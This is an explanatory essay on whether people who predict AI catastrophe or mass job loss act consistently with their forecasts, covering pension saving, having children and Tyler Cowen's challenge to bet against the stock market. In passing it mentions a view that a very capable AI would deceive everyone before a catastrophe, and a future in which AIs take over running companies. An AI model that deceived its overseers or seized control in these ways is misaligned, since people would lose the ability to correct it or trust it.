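# Do people who predict AI catastrophe act as if they believe it? The inconsistency critique in debates on AI risk and jobs

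## What the critique says and the steps it rests on

The inconsistency critique is the argument that someone's conduct does not fit their forecast, so we should doubt the forecast or their sincerity. In debates about AI, critics aim it at people who predict that AI will kill everyone or end most paid work, but who still pay into pensions, raise children and plan their careers much as their neighbours do.

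Paul Bloom, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, gives an example. At a festival panel on AI, he heard a computer science professor say there was a 99% chance of human extinction within about ten years. The professor was funny about it, and explained how an AI might use bitcoin to bribe strangers into making a lethal virus. Afterwards Bloom asked him whether he was saving for his children's education or for retirement. The professor avoided the questions, which Bloom thought was fair because the man's finances were none of his business. But Bloom guessed that the professor saw the point of the questions, and that the forecast had no effect on how he lived.

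Bloom never learned what the professor did with his money. He only saw the professor avoid a question, and he offered the rest as a bet.

A blunter version of the critique leaves out the bet. The blogger Ball (2026), in *No one truly believes in God ... or the Singularity*, writes that "none of the AI End-Time Doomers have actually changed their lives". ("Doomer" is a common and often dismissive label for people who think AI catastrophe likely.) Ball compares them to religious believers. He says he would look forward to dying if he truly believed that death led to permanent ecstasy. Believers mostly don't look forward to it, so he doubts that they believe this.

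### The argument in four steps

Laid out in full, the critique runs like this:

1. Someone makes a forecast, for instance that AI will probably kill everyone within ten years.
2. That forecast implies certain conduct for anyone who holds it.
3. The forecaster does not behave that way.
4. So the forecaster is insincere, or less confident than they claim, or wrong.

The critique infers what people believe from how they act. This is a case of what economists call revealed preference, which means inferring what people want or believe from what they choose instead of what they say. The inference is reasonable because people can easily say things they don't believe. If a man calls a bridge unsafe but drives over it every morning, we might reasonably doubt that he means it. But a choice depends on both what someone believes and what they care about. The man may think the bridge is sound, or he may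 think it is unsafe but need the job on the other side.

The last step offers three conclusions, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

To show that forecasters are insincere, a critic has to show that they say things they do not believe, and it helps to identify a motive. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, backed him in public, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or fear marketing, coming weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Axios answered that influential figures had voiced the same view for years, among them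 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI. This is the right sort of answer to a charge of lying, because it shows that the claim predates the supposed motive and does not depend on examining Hubinger's finances.

The charge of overstated confidence can be true without any deceit, since someone can be sincerely worried and still announce a bigger or firmer number than the one they use to make decisions. The blogger Scott Alexander is unusually open about this in *My AI Opinions*, a long list of forecasts from June 2026. He puts his p(doom), his probability of an AI catastrophe, at 20%, but says the true figure is probably a few points higher or lower depending on whether governments pause AI development. He rounds because people get annoyed by numbers like 18%, and he concedes that he may be attached to "a certain number with socially useful properties", one that sounds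 neither too high nor too low. Evidence about how people arrive at their numbers, and what odds they would accept on them, helps show whether they overstate their confidence. The difference between 18% and 20% is trivial, but Bloom suspects a gap roughly as large as that between stating 99% and acting on 5%.

A forecaster's private life is at best indirect evidence of whether a forecast about AI is wrong. The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, attacks sweeping AI predictions almost entirely on grounds other than how forecasters live. He points to the long record of failed end-times movements, to the Human Genome Project, which he says changed far less than experts had promised, and to the errors that language models make. (Some of his technical claims, such as that these models cannot reason, have aged badly.) One of his examples conflicts with the inconsistency critique.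 Near the end of a careful article on screening embryos for disease risk, Alexander wondered whether people would still be growing old and getting diabetes in 2070. DeBoer took this as a collapse of rigour, but the inconsistency critique demands that forecasters let their view of AI affect what they say on other subjects, as Alexander did here.

The list of conclusions also omits the possibility that people believe the forecast but fail to act on it. DeBoer quotes the political scientist Yascha Mounk, who believes that AI will split history in two, admitting that "I too find it hard to act on that knowledge". DeBoer interprets this as virtue signalling, but a plainer reading is that Mounk means it. People who are sure that they should exercise, or write a will, often fail to do it for years, and nobody concludes that they secretly think these things are useless. Mounk's inaction may likewise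 result from weak willpower, in which case it is very little evidence about his forecast.

### How far the forecasts differ

The first step of the argument is hard to pin down because critics group together people who predict different things. Most of these people state their view as a p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. The term doesn't specify which disasters are comparable or the date by which one must occur. Liron Shapira, who interviews people about AI risk, puts his own figure at 50%. One of his guests, an economist, earlier gave him estimates of 0.1% for total extinction and perhaps 1% for the collapse of civilisation, but later became more worried.

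The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting contests. Respondents answered questions about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of all people within five years. The experts answered once for slow AI progress, where AI remains a capable assistant, and once for rapid progress, where AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

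| Forecaster | Event | Chance | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom's professor | Human extinction | 99% | About ten years |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, in Axios | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | No date |
| Alexander | The first AIs that humans could no longer stop want to eliminate humanity | 20% | No date |
| Hinton, in Axios | Human extinction | 10–20% | No date |
| Hubinger, in Axios | Human extinction | Over 10% | Ten years |
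| Shapira | Disaster from a sudden runaway jump in AI ability | 10% | One or two years |
| Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 1%; 5%; 10% | 2030; 2050; 2100 |
| Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress | The same | 0.08%; 1%; 2% | 2030; 2050; 2100 |

The rows measure different quantities. Extinction is a much stricter outcome than the death of a tenth of humanity, so the median expert's probability of extinction must be lower than the figures shown. Even so, Hubinger's probability of extinction within ten years is at least twice the probability that the median expert, assuming rapid progress, gives the lesser catastrophe by 2050.

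A single person's estimate can also double depending on how catastrophe is defined. Alexander's 20% covers only AIs with the goal of eliminating humanity. If that does not happen, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently limits human potential, such as a regime with abhorrent values controlling the AI, or a nuclear war on the way there. The two risks total 44% (20%, plus 30% of the remaining 80%). His 20% also assumes that companies keep up their current safety efforts; if they did only what ordinary commercial incentives encourage, he would say 50%.

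Predicted dates differ as much as the odds do. Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, but he thinks it as likely as not that ten years or more will pass before AI actually does even half of them. In his most likely scenario, capable AI arrives in 2031, more than half of jobs are automated by the late 2030s, and humans lose the ability to stop a hostile AI around then or in the early 2040s. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed experts in April and May using a stricter definition, AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave such AI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and named 2050 as the midpoint if it does arrive. Most of these experts (57.5%)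 expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

### What a forecast implies for action

The critique needs a link from the forecast to the conduct, and the usual link is expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. Suppose a course of training costs $100,000 now and will bring in an extra $200,000 ten years from now, provided there is still an economy to earn it in. At a 10% chance of extinction before then, the expected return is 90% of $200,000, or $180,000, and the course is still a good buy. At 99% the expected return is $2,000. The decision flips at 50%. (A real buyer would also mark down money that arrives late, which moves the threshold but not the point.)

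So Bloom's question was a fair one to put to Bloom's professor. Put to Hubinger, it loses most of its force.

The contrast is clearer in hazard rates, where a hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the professor's 99% is spread evenly over ten years, it is about 37% a year, worse than Russian roulette with two bullets in the cylinder. Hubinger's 10% is about 1% a year. Shapira gives the same 1% a year to a nuclear war that sends humanity back to the Stone Age, a danger he thinks the world badly underrates. Nobody expects a person who agrees with him about nuclear war to cash in their pension, and a 1% yearly risk from AI calls for no more upheaval in private life than the same risk from nuclear war.

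A 10% forecast does call for effort to lower the risk. Ten per cent of eight billion people is 800 million expected deaths. Axios wrote that inside an AI company a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while almost nobody would accept such a risk from a plane, a drug or a reactor. The plane comparison is apt for public policy but misleading for private conduct, because a passenger who hears that a flight has a one in ten chance of crashing can refuse to board. Nobody can opt out of an AI catastrophe, so a worried person can only try to prevent it. For people with forecasts in this range, critics should therefore look at careers, donations and politics. Alexander, whose forecast is 20%, says that he supports campaigning for a pause in AI development, "nervously but committedly". Coxon quit his job. Ball's "none" was not true by September, if it ever was.

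Some people in the field think that once the probability of doom exceeds 10%, it is obvious what one ought to do. The essay *Varieties of Doom* objects to this. Its author used to give an estimate of 12% in private conversation, while complaining that "doom" conflated several separate ideas. The objection seems right, because a 12% risk is a strong reason to do something but does not settle whether to join a safety team, campaign against the company that employs it, or work on some other danger.

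How a forecaster would handle money depends on which outcome they expect, as well as how likely they think it is. Someone sure of extinction would spend early, because money is worth nothing afterwards. Someone who expected mass unemployment in a world that otherwise carried on would save more and try to own assets that gain from automation, because they would lose their wages but still owe rent. Someone who expected sudden abundance would also have reason to spend, because there is little sense in going without now to provide for a future in which everyone is rich. Diligent saving may therefore be inconsistent with predicting extinction or abundance, but it is good evidence that a forecaster takes mass unemployment seriously.

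Many forecasters assign some probability to all three outcomes. Alexander gives a 20% chance to AIs that want humanity gone, 20% to an AI-made underclass that lasts more than a generation, and 40% to a 2100 that looks like utopia to the people living then. No single way of life suits all three outcomes, so a sensible plan would hedge, and a hedged plan looks much like an ordinary one to an observer.

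The argument can also fail when applied to forecasts about jobs, because someone can expect powerful AI without expecting mass unemployment. The Forecasting Research Institute's working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) found that experts disagree about the economy mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to it, and much less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. The economists in the study gave a 14% chance to rapid progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. If that happens, they expect the share of American adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the drop, or some 10 million jobs. That is a large change, but it is spread over a quarter of a century in a scenario they think unlikely, so an economist who goes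 on training graduate students and paying into a pension is acting consistently with that forecast.

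## Saving for retirement and raising children

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has answered the question that Bloom's professor dodged. The institute is a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on making advanced AI behave as intended. Soares still has the 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, that he opened as an engineer at Google, but he has not paid into it for about ten years. In October 2026 a podcast host asked him whether he saw more than a 50% chance of humans being gone within ten years. Soares replied, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point", as Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*.

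A year earlier, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025) reported much the same answer from him and a similar one from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit. Hendrycks expected AI to have automated everything by the time he could draw a pension, if people were still around.

Hendrycks had given a different reason in 2023, when he told Marketplace that he saw a substantial risk of catastrophe over the longer run and wanted to be able to get at his money (*How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution*, 2023). Someone who keeps money out of a pension for that reason may still be saving. Others skip the pension because they are optimists. *Je n'épargne pas pour ma retraite* (Pujol, 2026) discusses Soares alongside Elon Musk, who in January 2026 also told people not to worry about retirement, but for the opposite reason. An empty retirement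 account is therefore a sign that its owner expects an unusual future, but it doesn't show whether they expect a good or a bad one.

Rob Price of Business Insider found AI workers in Silicon Valley who had gone further. The Chinese blog 不懂经 (2026), in *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光*, translated his report. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told him that he has less money each year than the year before. A safety researcher who goes by the name Henry sees about a 50% chance that AI will threaten human survival within a few years. He gives a third of his income to AI safety nonprofits and has sworn off dating so that he can concentrate on the work. He was also planning a shelter against engineered germs, a pressurised tent with air filters and three years of food, for under $10,000. (The food is for a catastrophe that some people survive.)

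Some members of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where people discuss how to do the most good, describe holding back on retirement saving, while others describe continuing to save. One recalls a safety researcher saying in 2022 that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, because they all doubted they would need it. Another regretted every pension payment after a week of AI announcements in early 2024. Others pay in as before, and one suggests that people who work on preventing catastrophe should regard the pension as a performance bonus. On LessWrong, a forum with many readers who worry about AI, the first two replies to *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* (Annapurna, 2026) argued for saving.

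All of this evidence is anecdotal, since reporters look for people who do unusual things and forum threads attract whoever chooses to answer. There seems to be no survey that compares people's AI timelines with what they save or whether they have children, so nobody knows how typical Soares is of people who share his forecast.

### How much a forecast should change saving

It is possible to work out roughly what each forecast calls for. The first step is to turn a forecast into a hazard rate. If someone gives a probability *p* of extinction within *T* years, and the danger is the same throughout, then the hazard rate is

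h = −ln(1 − p) / T

A forecast of 20% over 15 years comes to about 1.5% a year, 50% over 10 years to about 7%, and 99% over 10 years to about 46%. (The last figure is a continuous rate. Because it applies to a constantly shrinking chance of survival, it removes 37% of that chance over a full year, which is the yearly risk for Bloom's professor.) People who move in the same circles can differ this much. At an AI governance event in London in 2023, guests stuck notes on a chart to show their forecasts. The biggest cluster was around a 25% chance of catastrophe in about 20 years, or 1.4% a year, and the second biggest around 75% in about seven years, or 20% a year.

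The second step is a rule for saving. Economists usually start from the life-cycle hypothesis, for which Franco Modigliani won a Nobel prize in 1985. People save while they earn and spend the savings in retirement, so that their standard of living stays fairly level, as the Minneapolis Fed explains in *The complex economics of growing old*. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, extended the theory to people who may die before they finish the plan. In a simple version of the rule,

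growth rate of planned spending = (r − ρ − h) / γ

Here *r* is the return on savings after inflation, *ρ* is ordinary impatience and *h* is the hazard rate. *γ* measures how quickly extra spending loses its appeal, so a person with a high *γ* dislikes plans that mix rich years with poor ones. The hazard rate enters the equation in the same way as *ρ*, so a risk of extinction has the same effect as extra impatience.

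Suppose a 35-year-old has steady wages and no savings, and will retire at 65 and live to 90 unless AI kills everyone first. Suppose also that savings earn 3% a year after inflation, that ordinary impatience leads the person to discount future spending by 3% a year, which cancels out the interest, and that *γ* is 2, a common assumption. Planned spending in any future year is then proportional to the square root of the chance of reaching that year. Someone with an 80% chance of reaching a given year plans to spend 89% as much that year as today, and someone with a 1% chance plans to spend 10% as much. Lifetime spending has to equal lifetime wages, after allowing for interest, and this determines the share of income to save now.

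| Forecast of extinction | Hazard rate | Share of income saved now, if the danger then ends | Share saved now, if the danger continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 27% | 27% |
| 10% over 10 years (Hubinger's minimum) | 1.1% | 23% | 19% |
| 20% over 15 years | 1.5% | 20% | 15% |
| 50% over 10 years (Soares's minimum) | 6.9% | 3% | Nothing |
| 99% over 10 years (Bloom's professor) | 46% | Nothing | Nothing |

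Someone with the 20% forecast should cut their saving from 27% to 20% of income if the danger then ends. This change is real but observers wouldn't notice it, because people with identical views about AI differ by more than that for other reasons. Soares behaves almost exactly as the rule requires. By the same arithmetic, the professor should want to spend 3.7 times his income and should be using up any savings he has.

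The results in the middle of the table are sensitive to *γ*. If *γ* is 3, which represents a stronger fear of a poor old age, the 50% forecaster saves 11% instead of 3%, while the 20% forecaster's rate hardly changes, at 22%. So a critic can say with some confidence what people with very low or very high forecasts should do, but at around 50% a sensible person might save a moderate amount or very little.

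*How much money should we be saving for retirement?* (Denkenberger, 2025) suggests a shortcut, which is to multiply the amount you would normally save by the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before you retire. With an 80% chance of no transformative AI, this means saving four-fifths of the normal amount, close to the three-quarters in the table. With a 50% chance, it means saving half, far more than the table's 3%. Denkenberger thinks even the shortcut may be a little low for someone who wants the usual confidence of not running out of money. It suits people who mainly want security in old age, whereas the life-cycle method gives up some of that security to let them spend more now.

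Forecasters who put off saving and turn out to be wrong can catch up, but the longer they waited, the harder it is. One reply to Annapurna pointed out that someone who sees only a one in five chance of living past the next two years still has to plan for surviving. That is true, but they can wait two years to start saving. With a 3% return, the first two years of a thirty-year saving plan supply only about 10% of the final savings, while the first ten supply 44%. Soares has already gone without ten years of contributions, and a forecast he made in 2026 cannot justify what he did in 2016 unless he held a similar forecast then.

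Extinction also differs from an ordinary early death because no one can insure against it. *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, a later paper in the same line as Yaari's, assumes that people can buy fairly priced annuities, which insure them against outliving their savings by paying an income for life. Money from buyers who die early goes to those who live longer, so survivors earn a higher return. With fair prices, this extra return exactly cancels the extra impatience that the risk of death causes. Annuities can't do this for extinction risk, because nobody outlives the others. In the model in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), both kinds of risk make people want to consume earlier. Since annuities can offset only one of them, extinction risk should, if anything, reduce saving more than an equal risk of dying alone.

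### What money might be worth afterwards

The table assumes that wages continue and that money keeps its value. Forecasts about AI put both in doubt.

*Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, a LessWrong post about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), first advises readers to take a trip to Italy. It argues that abundance and extinction are both reasons to spend early. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) describes the same reasoning in an economics paper by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish.

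A commenter on *Eleven Practical Ways* disagreed, asking why people shouldn't save their money if $1,000 could become $1 million by 2040 and there will be better things to buy by then. But enormous returns also make saving less necessary. Someone who wants only a comfortable old age, and expects their money to grow a thousandfold, can save a thousandth as much. The commenter's argument works for people who want much more than comfort, and the comment goes on to mention buying fractions of galaxies.

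Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, gives a better reason to save. In this model, AI takes over work, and income that used to go to workers goes to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of the automated labour depends on its wealth when the AI is invented. Because relative wealth is what counts, a thousandfold gain for everyone doesn't help, and households have a reason to save hard before the invention.

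The choice of investment could matter as much as the amount. A later paper by Maresca, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), models an economy whose growth jumps from 2% to 11% a year. In the model, the return on safe assets falls to near zero, while the extra return investors expect from shares rises from 6% to over 20%. A cautious saver who held government bonds in such an economy might gain very little from saving.

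Todd (2024), in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, advises people to build up large savings before AI drives down wages. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI which replaces workers will make ownership more important, contrary to the common view that money will stop mattering. Under the saving rule, the 35-year-old in the example should save 68% of their income now if they expect wages to stop for good in ten years, with no other income and no fall in prices.

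Adding a risk of extinction changes this less than one might expect. If the same person sees a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, and expects all survivors to lose their wages at that point, they should still save 57%. Savings are useful only if the saver survives, and a survivor without wages would badly need them. Two people with the same p(doom) may therefore have good reason to save 3% and 57% of their incomes, depending on what they expect to happen if humanity survives. Soares told the podcast that he is "not really an AI job apocalypse guy", which fits with his empty 401(k). Hendrycks expects full automation, so he needs a further belief to justify his own empty 401(k), such as that survivors will share in the wealth or that money will no longer matter.

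Under American tax law, paying into a retirement account commits people to less than it appears to. In *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines*, Jeff Kaufman (2024) addresses people who avoid these accounts because they expect either utopia or death. He compares an ordinary investment account with a Roth 401(k), where people contribute after-tax money and owe no tax on the growth. If the employer allows it, savers can move the money into a Roth IRA, a personal version of the account, and withdraw their own contributions without tax or penalty. Five years after opening the account, they also have ways to withdraw the growth early. An ordinary investment account lacks this tax break and offers less protection in bankruptcy and lawsuits.

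In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimates that emptying a retirement account early costs 10% of the money plus the tax due, and takes about a week. After a few years, the tax savings outweigh the penalty. An employer's contribution can outweigh it immediately. If an employer adds 50 cents to every dollar, a worker who pays in $1,000 and later withdraws the whole $1,500 has $1,350 left after the penalty, before tax and any growth. A worker who expects the world to end in eight years could contribute now and spend the money in year five. A retirement contribution is therefore weak evidence of what a forecaster believes, at least where the employer matches it. Whether the forecaster plans to leave the money in the account is better evidence.

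### Having children

Bloom asked the professor about saving for his children's education, which is a question about money. Whether to have children is a different kind of question, and critics are wrong to conflate the two.

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who studies AI, and his wife Sharon told Marketplace in 2023 that they were not saving for college for their children, then eight and six. They expected AI to be smarter than most people by the time the children were old enough to go, and could see no point in a degree. They spent some of the money on an expensive holiday. Their forecast changed their plans for college but gave them no reason to regret having children.

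A pension pays out only in retirement, but most parents value a child's life from the day it starts. If a child would otherwise live to 80 and the danger ends with the forecast period, the forecasts in the table can be converted into life expectancies. A 20% risk over 15 years gives the child about 65 years of life, a 50% risk over ten years gives 42, and a 99% risk gives under three. The last figure would make most people hesitate to have a child. The first is longer than the life expectancy of most generations in history, and their parents still had children, though few had much choice.

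Whether people who expect catastrophe should have children depends on what they think a short life is worth, as well as on how likely they think catastrophe is. Mowshowitz, who thinks it very likely that advanced AI would destroy everything of value if humanity built it soon, tells worried readers to have children anyway. He would "much rather exist for a bit than never exist at all", and he thinks that children give their parents hope and something to protect. Another person with the same forecast might find it cruel to bring a child into such a world. Both would be acting on their beliefs, so a worried researcher's choice to have a baby tells a critic something about the researcher's ethics but almost nothing about their p(doom).

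Some people do hesitate to save or have children. A reader who commented on Mowshowitz's blog was saving less than a few years before, had stopped putting off things on a bucket list, and thought biological children less likely than before. But the reader also mentioned that the couple would not be ready for children for three years, that the partner was older, and that adoption was still possible, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to AI. Henry vowed not to date because he wants the time for his work. Mowshowitz accepts that reason only for a handful of people who are unusually well placed to help, and he tells his readers that they are not among them.

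### Why ordinary conduct persists

Most of the people in these accounts who still save have forecasts under which saving makes sense. But some may have changed their lives less than their forecasts warrant, and their defenders often blame social convention. People who expect a normal future can follow a familiar plan of studying, getting a job, buying a house and paying into a pension. No such plan exists for a world that may end in 2035, so anyone who wants to live by that forecast has to invent one and explain it to their family. They may also lose the trust of people they need. For example, an official would probably take a researcher less seriously after learning that they had spent their retirement savings on travel and a bunker.

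Mowshowitz makes a version of this case under the slogan "Normal Life is Worth Living". He argues that a normal future might still happen, and that the people who love you need you to be ready for it. Living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a week or a month, he says, but it feels empty long before a decade has passed. He advises against taking on debt, apart from a mortgage, because it will still have to be repaid if the world survives. He also warns that people who have made it hard to return to a normal life find it hard to admit a mistake. But if someone says that the world is definitely ending very soon, he thinks it is fair to check whether they are acting accordingly.

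If convention holds people back, then forecasters should behave more unusually when the people around them share the forecast. The anecdotes fit this. At the London workplace where everyone doubted that they would need a pension, everyone contributed the minimum, and Price found his big spenders in Silicon Valley, where colleagues are less likely to be shocked. But people in such places may also have more extreme forecasts, which would produce the same pattern, and they may copy each other's forecasts as well as habits. Mowshowitz recalls an earlier episode in which people around him acted on confident predictions that made little sense, and he attributes this largely to people picking up beliefs from their friends. Dramatic conduct may therefore show that a person is sincere, but the conduct and the forecast can both come from the same social circle.

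The behaviour of people close to death also suggests that ordinary spending doesn't prove someone disbelieves their own prediction of catastrophe, since few would doubt that the dying expect to die soon. Research on people with fatal diagnoses finds that they spend more on medical care and moderately change how they give, invest and run down savings, but their economic behaviour otherwise changes surprisingly little. *Lifetime Uncertainty*, an economics text, notes that old people in general also run down their wealth more slowly than the basic life-cycle model predicts.

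It does not show that convention is the cause, though. In some economic models, the behaviour results from denial, meaning that people never fully take in that they will die. People can also have sensible reasons for it. An 85-year-old may live to 100 and need the money. Someone with a fatal illness may feel too unwell to enjoy a cruise, and may prefer to leave the money to their children. The first reason applies to a forecaster who sees a 20% or even a 50% chance of extinction, because they too may live much longer than they fear. The other two do not apply to a healthy person who is 99% sure that everyone will be dead in ten years, because that person can still enjoy the cruise and expects to have no heirs.

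## Tyler Cowen's challenge to bet against the stock market

People who stop paying into a pension because they expect catastrophe have more to spend now, but they earn nothing from being right. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, thinks they should also hold investments that gain value as the danger becomes clear. He put this to effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI, in *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes. Cowen admired how readily they learn new subjects, from bed nets to asteroids, but said he had never met one who understood finance equally well. He asked whether they had considered being "short the market", so that they would gain if share prices fell.

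### Ways to profit from a crash

The most direct way to bet against the stock market is short selling. The seller borrows a share, sells it for $100, and later buys a replacement to give back. If the price has dropped to $60 by then, the seller keeps $40, less fees. If it has risen to $300, the seller has lost $200, and the potential loss has no limit. Someone who expects AI to produce a boom and then a disaster could go broke during the boom.

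A put option, a contract that pays out if the price of an asset falls below a set level before a set date, limits the buyer's loss to what they paid for it. Suppose, for illustration, that a share index stands at 7,000 and someone pays $50 for a one-year put with a level of 4,900. If the index stays above 4,900, the buyer loses the $50. If it ends the year at 3,900, the put pays the $1,000 difference, 20 times its cost. That requires a 44% fall, but the owner can also sell the put early, and in a panic other people may pay a lot for it before the index gets near 4,900.

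Volatility products gain value when investors expect share prices to swing more than usual. The best known follow the VIX, an index of how much option prices imply American shares will move. Nobody can buy the VIX itself, so funds hold futures contracts on it. In calm times they keep replacing contracts that are about to expire with more expensive ones, which reduces the funds' value. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum who tried to follow Cowen's advice found that one such fund had lost 90% in about five years. The panic at the start of the Covid pandemic only returned it to its price of three and a half years earlier.

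### Ten answers Cowen rejects

Cowen listed ten replies that he kept hearing, and mostly left readers to work out what was wrong with them. Some people asked why they should have to gamble, or said that they didn't know how to short and that amateurs shouldn't try. Some said that they had already made money on the chipmaker Nvidia, that they expected to earn more by keeping the stock, or that they owned no shares. Others asked whether the stock market had predicted Hitler and the Second World War. The remaining replies were that the end might come too suddenly for anyone to profit, that nobody knows the date, that money is no use if the world is ending, and that things will be really great if it doesn't end.

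Cowen had never heard anyone promise to study finance or say that AI would soon be good enough to plan the trade for them. He found the second omission especially odd in people who expect AI to be capable of killing them. He did credit the blogger Aella, a pessimist about AI who he believed was in effect short the market.

Cowen is right that betting against the market need not be gambling. A person who already faces a risk can reduce it by buying something that pays if it happens, as homeowners do with fire insurance. Not knowing the date is also a poor excuse, because a buyer can renew a put option every year. But the objection that money would be useless at the end of the world is serious. Soares neglects his 401(k) for the same reason, and the saving rule in the previous section supports it.

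Cowen addressed that question in an addendum. For the trade to pay out, prices only have to fall "once people recognize doom might be coming, not when doom finally arrives". Most of the later argument is about whether prices will fall before the catastrophe.

### The exchange of August 2026

Tom Chivers, a British science journalist, replied that his median expectation was that AI would boost the economy enormously, so betting against the market would be a terrible idea. He also saw a smaller but real risk that AI would kill everyone, in which case the bet would be pointless.

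Cowen quoted this in the Marginal Revolution post *Mistakes in financial economics* and replied that Chivers could have both by spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts with strike prices far below current prices and keeping the rest of his money in shares. If the worry proved mistaken, Chivers could think of the puts as insurance he hadn't needed. Cowen also thinks that many and perhaps almost all of the bad scenarios include moments of great alarm, when Chivers could sell the puts at a profit well before everyone dies. He added that if markets are bad at pricing rare risks, as some of his critics say, the puts should be cheap.

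This fully answers the first half of Chivers's objection, but the answer to the second half depends on the scenario. Another critic argued that there would be no moments of alarm, because AIs would control all the infrastructure before any human began to worry. Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* that the critic was a human who was already worrying.

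In the same post, Cowen answers Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, who had relayed objections from the blog's comments section. One was that worriers don't know which shares to short. Cowen replied that the risk then can't be very systemic, since the whole market would fall in a general disaster. He told people unsure of the timing that nobody needs a ten-year option, and that they should buy some puts if they expect calamities within the decade and think the evidence is mounting.

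The reply about shares depends on the assumption that what is bad for people is bad for shareholders. The Effective Altruism Forum member who looked into volatility funds described a future in which AIs have largely taken over running companies. Valuations soar as the AIs trade with one another, while life gets worse for humans. In that future, an index put would expire worthless. The member distinguished three kinds of bad future: a slow one in which shares keep rising, a slow one in which they crash, and a sudden one, with a hedge helping only in the second.

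The same writer asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to find a hedge for someone who saw a 10% chance of a really bad outcome at an unknown time four to twenty years away. Claude considered long-dated puts, cheap puts with strike prices far below the market, volatility products, gold and bitcoin, and found none suitable. Most are better suited to shorter periods, and insuring a portfolio for 16 years gets very expensive. The writer conceded that some kind of insurance was not a ridiculous idea but doubted it was worth the cost.

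Cowen also replies to people who expect a sudden end that if they buy the puts out of savings and the world ends overnight, they will never have had to spend less on themselves. This is true of people who would otherwise have left the money in the bank, but less true of Henry, the safety researcher who gives away a third of his income, because the $10,000 a year he would spend on puts might well come out of what he gives to the cause.

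### Why nobody else would be persuaded

Cowen also makes an argument that is more about evidence than money. At a 2024 conference in Berkeley, many people worried about AI insisted to him that catastrophe would come as a complete surprise, because a very capable AI would deceive everyone. In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument*, he reasons that if share prices will not fall even partly in advance, then neither events in the meantime nor further thought about the arguments will persuade any more investors. Since the worriers are already persuaded, Cowen asks what they know that could fail to spread for the next twenty years.

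The argument has some force, but it assumes that investors who become persuaded will drive prices down a long way. If every investor accepted a 20% chance of extinction within 15 years, with no danger afterwards, shares would still pay all their dividends in 80% of futures, so their value would fall by at most about a fifth. A put that pays only after a 30% fall would expire worthless, unless the owner sold it during a panic. Evidence that convinced investors AI was dangerous would probably also convince them it was powerful, which would raise the profits they expected. Worry about extinction has spread a good deal since Cowen's first post, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has risen from about 5,800 to about 7,290.

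The argument works better with higher forecasts. If investors came to agree with Bloom's professor, shares would lose nearly all their value. So he has to believe that his evidence justifies 99% certainty but will persuade almost no investors until it is too late. The doubts of AI experts are a bigger problem for him than those of investors. He could say that investors have no patience for theoretical arguments about how an advanced AI would behave, but AI experts have heard those arguments, and the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 even if progress is rapid.

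Betting against the market can work when investors are merely slow to react, as they were in early 2020. People who followed the Covid outbreak closely could see a pandemic coming weeks before share prices reflected it. Prices then fell by about a third in five weeks, and anyone who had bought put options in January had plenty of time to collect their profits.

### What a put is worth to someone who is worried

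Cowen suspects that worriers don't buy puts because, deep down, they sense that AI "really won't be that bad after all". His inference is fair only if puts would be a good purchase for someone with their forecast.

A 20% chance of catastrophe over 15 years is about 1.5% a year. If half of these catastrophes follow a market crash that leaves the owner of put options time to cash in, the risk adds 0.74 percentage points to the yearly chance of a payout. If the puts pay 20 times their cost, that raises the expected payoff by about 15 cents per dollar spent.

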